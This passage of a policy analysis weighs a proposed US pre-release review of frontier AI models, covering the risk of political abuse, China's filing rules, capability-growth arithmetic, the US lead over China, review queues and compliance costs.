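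The main political objection is that a president could use the power to punish a company or help its rivals. That danger already exists. ARI (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record shows two cases, too few to support "regularly", but nobody has published the criteria for either. A law could require written reasons, a hearing and prompt court review. The FRONTIER Act includes the first two, but a developer could wait up to 45 days for court review.

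A legal power to review models also requires testers whom both sides trust. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the testing at first because there is no developed market of private assessors. Khan similarly argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. That independence would be harder to defend if the testers answered to the White House, as some CAISI officials reportedly now do.

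The case for requiring approval is strongest for open-weight models, because they cannot be recalled after release. It is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch them off, as Anthropic did with Fable within hours. A power to suspend these models can therefore prevent much of the harm that an approval requirement would, without delaying every safe model. Suspension would still come too late to prevent harm done in the first hours, or inside the company before release.

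## What delay costs developers and the country

A review takes time even if officials can't block the release. Opponents of the May order objected mainly to that lost time.

### The case against waiting

David Sacks feared de facto licensing, and also that review would slow American AI development and hand China the lead, as Frazier and Rozenshtein summarise his argument. AI companies also said that Chinese firms faced no equivalent requirements, according to The Next Web. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley".

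Short product cycles make each week of waiting more expensive. At the pace in Neil Chilson's example, six models in three months, the industry would release two more models during a 30-day review and six during a 90-day one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, explains in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and earn much of that back in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A delay shortens this profitable period but doesn't reduce the cost of training.

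Not all the companies shared this view. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft, and Axios found that technology companies broadly favoured testing. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was willing to accept reviews that took "a few days or a few weeks".

### China's own filing rules

Chinese developers face checks before release. According to Forbes, the Interim Measures of 2023 require a company whose generative AI service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, this covers chatbots for the general public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps the registers.

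These checks have a different purpose from the American ones. They are closely tied to censorship and state supervision, and a company can pass them with a model that is very good at hacking. They apply only to services for the public inside China, so a developer does not need an assessment to publish a model's weights for foreigners to download or to use a model internally.

The companies' claim is therefore wrong about the Chinese market but largely right about markets where Chinese and American developers compete. RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned after the June restrictions that limits on American releases could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

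### How much progress fits into a review

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises by about 14 × d/365 points during a delay of d days.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) during a delay of d days.

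| Window | Where it comes from | Index points | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some companies' preference in May | 0.5 | 1.09 times |
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409 | 1.2 | 1.21 times |
| 45 days | Warner's AI Safety Board bill | 1.7 | 1.33 times |
| 90 days | The May draft | 3.5 | 1.77 times |

The best public models can handle tasks of up to about 27 hours. On this trend, a company 30 days ahead of them would have a model that could handle tasks of up to about 33 hours. Thirty days of progress on the index is less than the uncertainty in one model's score, which is about three points either way for the leading models.

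Progress may have sped up recently. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The earlier trend predicted about 168. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the old rate, scores would rise by 2.3 index points in 30 days and 6.9 points in 90 days.

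The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, horizons would grow by a factor of 1.68 or 1.88, respectively, over 90 days.

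It is less clear what the horizons mean for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated by METR's method were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If Naam is right, customers lose less during a review than the last column of the table suggests.

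### The lead over China

The American lead is hard to measure in months because developers release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 describes three methods: comparing a Chinese model with the American model that scores just above it, comparing it with the one that scores just below it, or fitting a trend line.

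Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot released on 16 July, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. The first American model to score higher, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out 133 days earlier. The American record-holder just below Kimi K3's score came out 161 days earlier, and Epoch's trend line reached that score about 156 days earlier. The American lead is therefore about four and a half to five and a half months, depending on the method.

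Other estimates vary more widely. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model in October scored about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. In the smallest recent estimate, the newer Kimi model matched one American model within 93 days, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

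| Estimate | American lead | Share lost in 30 days | Share lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, December | 93 days | 32% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 against Epoch's trend, July | 5 months | 19% | 58% |
| Mantell and Stewart, cyber only, October | 6 to 7 months | 15% | 45% |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 14% | 42% |
| Ahmed, possible future gap | Up to 9 months | 11% | 33% |

These shares assume that every American model is delayed by the full review window while Chinese models come out on time. A 30-day review would then leave most of the lead intact on any of these estimates. Sacks had better grounds for objecting to the 90-day draft, because losing half the lead would be serious, and the first row suggests that a 90-day delay could eliminate nearly all of it.

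But that row probably understates the American lead, because it compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with only one American model. The same Kimi model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. The American lead also looks larger in hacking ability, the area that the federal review covers. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a joint American and British hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

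Some measures of the gap need more caution than others. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind and the gap to be widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that independent measures showed a roughly constant gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. At the other extreme, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a performance gap of only 2.7% in April.

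Computing power probably affects the US lead over China more than a month of review would. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Ahmed's forecast that the gap will widen depends on chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers.

### The lead over other American companies

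American developers are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index in mid-November, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* When GPT-6 Astra took the lead earlier in the autumn, it scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

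OpenAI's two-point lead equaled about 52 days of progress. A 30-day wait that applied only to OpenAI would have used up more than half of that lead, and a 90-day wait would have put OpenAI behind. A voluntary review can have the same effect if rivals don't take part. A wait that applied equally to all developers would not change their order.

The revenue a developer loses also depends on whether it alone has to wait or all developers do. The record on Epoch's index has passed from one developer to another 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, or about once every 111 days. Suppose a model earns $1 billion, spread evenly over 111 days, before a rival overtakes it. If only its developer has to wait 30 days, that developer loses about $270 million. If all developers wait, the 111 days start and end a month later, and the main cost is getting the money late, which comes to about $8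 million at 10% annual interest. The real loss would be smaller in both cases because the company can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

Ball also worries about the data centres that companies are building to serve customers around the world. Investors might panic if the government allowed only about 100 companies to use the best models. This is a strong argument against restrictions with no end date, like those of June. A fixed 30-day wait would not reduce the number of customers, so it would alarm investors much less.

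### Why the real delay should be shorter

The calculations so far treat every day of review as a day of delay, but developers also test their own models before release. If a review lasts R days and the company would have spent T days on its own final tests anyway, running the two together delays the release by

max(0, R − T)

With four weeks of company testing, a 14-day review adds no delay, a 30-day review adds two days, a 45-day review adds 17, and a 90-day review adds 62. Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 therefore removes almost all of the delay in this example.

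Sacks, the most prominent opponent of the May draft, came to a similar view, accepting that a 30-day review need not delay releases. After Trump signed the June order, Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases". He also said that the order was meant for models with a real jump in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and not for small updates (both statements appear in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

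The later the review starts, the less it overlaps with company testing, and officials reportedly prefer a late start. With no overlap, a full 30-day window plus a month of partner access would mean a loss of 2.3 index points.

A fixed delay also doesn't accumulate. If each model comes out 30 days late, the tenth is 30 days late, not 300. During the delay, the developer's researchers can use the finished model to build the next one, unless the rule covers internal use. Chinese developers that learn from American models through distillation would also have to wait for the release, which might slow their progress.

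A delay could still slow research indirectly. A company might need income from one model to train the next, and Ball argues that developers can properly improve their safeguards only by watching how large numbers of people use a model. A longer delay would increase both effects.

### When many models arrive at once

Queues could make a review last longer than its official window. Epoch's data list ten American models released in the 17 days from 8 to 24 July 2026. If each had spent the 30 days before its launch in review, testers would have had all ten at once for two weeks.

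How many of the ten models would have needed a review depends on the rule. A rule covering only models that set a new record on the index would have applied to none of them, because none beat the record-holder, Claude Fable 5. A rule covering models within two points of the record would have applied to two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Four models set new records between 5 February and 9 June, about one every 41 days. At that pace, there would usually be no more than one model under review at a time if each review took 30 days, and two or three if each took 90 days.

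A narrow rule keeps the review queue short, but it can miss a model that is unusually good at hacking, because the index measures general ability and such a model may not set an overall record. To catch it, someone has to test models for hacking ability before deciding which ones to review.

If developers had to wait for a result, too few testers would cause long delays. In a simple model of a queue, with random arrivals and tests of varying length, the average time from submission to result is 1/(μ − λ) months. Here λ is the number of models that arrive each month and μ is the number that the testers can finish. Suppose two models arrive each month:

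| Tests that staff can finish in a month | Average time to a result |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 months |
| 3 | 1 month |
| 4 | 15 days |

If testers had capacity for only two models, the queue would keep growing. The release deadline in OpenAI's plan would prevent such delays, but some models would be released untested. Hiring more testers would avoid both problems and cost little compared with a month of a frontier model's sales.

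### What compliance costs

No developer appears to have published what a federal review costs it, so the evidence is indirect. Staff time is probably a small part of the total. If 50 engineers who cost $1 million a year each worked only on the review for 30 days, the company would spend about $4 million. That is much less than the revenue a company could lose if it alone had to delay a release.

Good tests are becoming expensive as models improve, because testers need to know how long people take to do the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. However, testers can use the same tasks on many models, so a shared government laboratory could spread the cost.

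Small developers, already at a disadvantage under secret rules, would find these costs harder to bear unless the review covered only the most capable models.

### Defenders, shutdowns and customers' trust

A delay also affects people who use AI to protect computer systems. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Epoch AI showed how little an attacker needs. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

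Criminals can download an open model without waiting for a review. Using the best closed models gives American defenders a lead of six to seven months, and a 30-day wait shortens it by a month. Trusted partners would lose that month too, because the order's window comes before their access, as Ferren also notes in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Once partners have the model, though, a later public release gives them more time to patch. For cyber defence, the best arrangement is therefore a short government review followed by a longer period of early access for partners.

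A developer can also lose time by releasing a model too early if a shutdown follows, as with the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. But avoiding an 18-day shutdown would not by itself justify delaying every model by 30 days. With overlap cutting the delay to two days, the review would save time overall if it prevented such a shutdown for more than one model in nine. These figures leave out the harm that a dangerous model could do to other people, which is the stronger reason to accept a delay.

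Frazier and Rozenshtein also expect large companies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt new models more readily if someone has checked them. Ball similarly predicts that uncertified developers would have few large corporate customers and would struggle to get insurance. Both predictions are plausible, but neither comes with sales data or a survey of buyers.

Price may matter more to many customers. Chinese open-weight models are far cheaper to use than American ones, according to a Mozilla study reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A customer who chooses a Chinese model for its price is unlikely to switch to an American rival because it has passed a review, especially if the results are secret.
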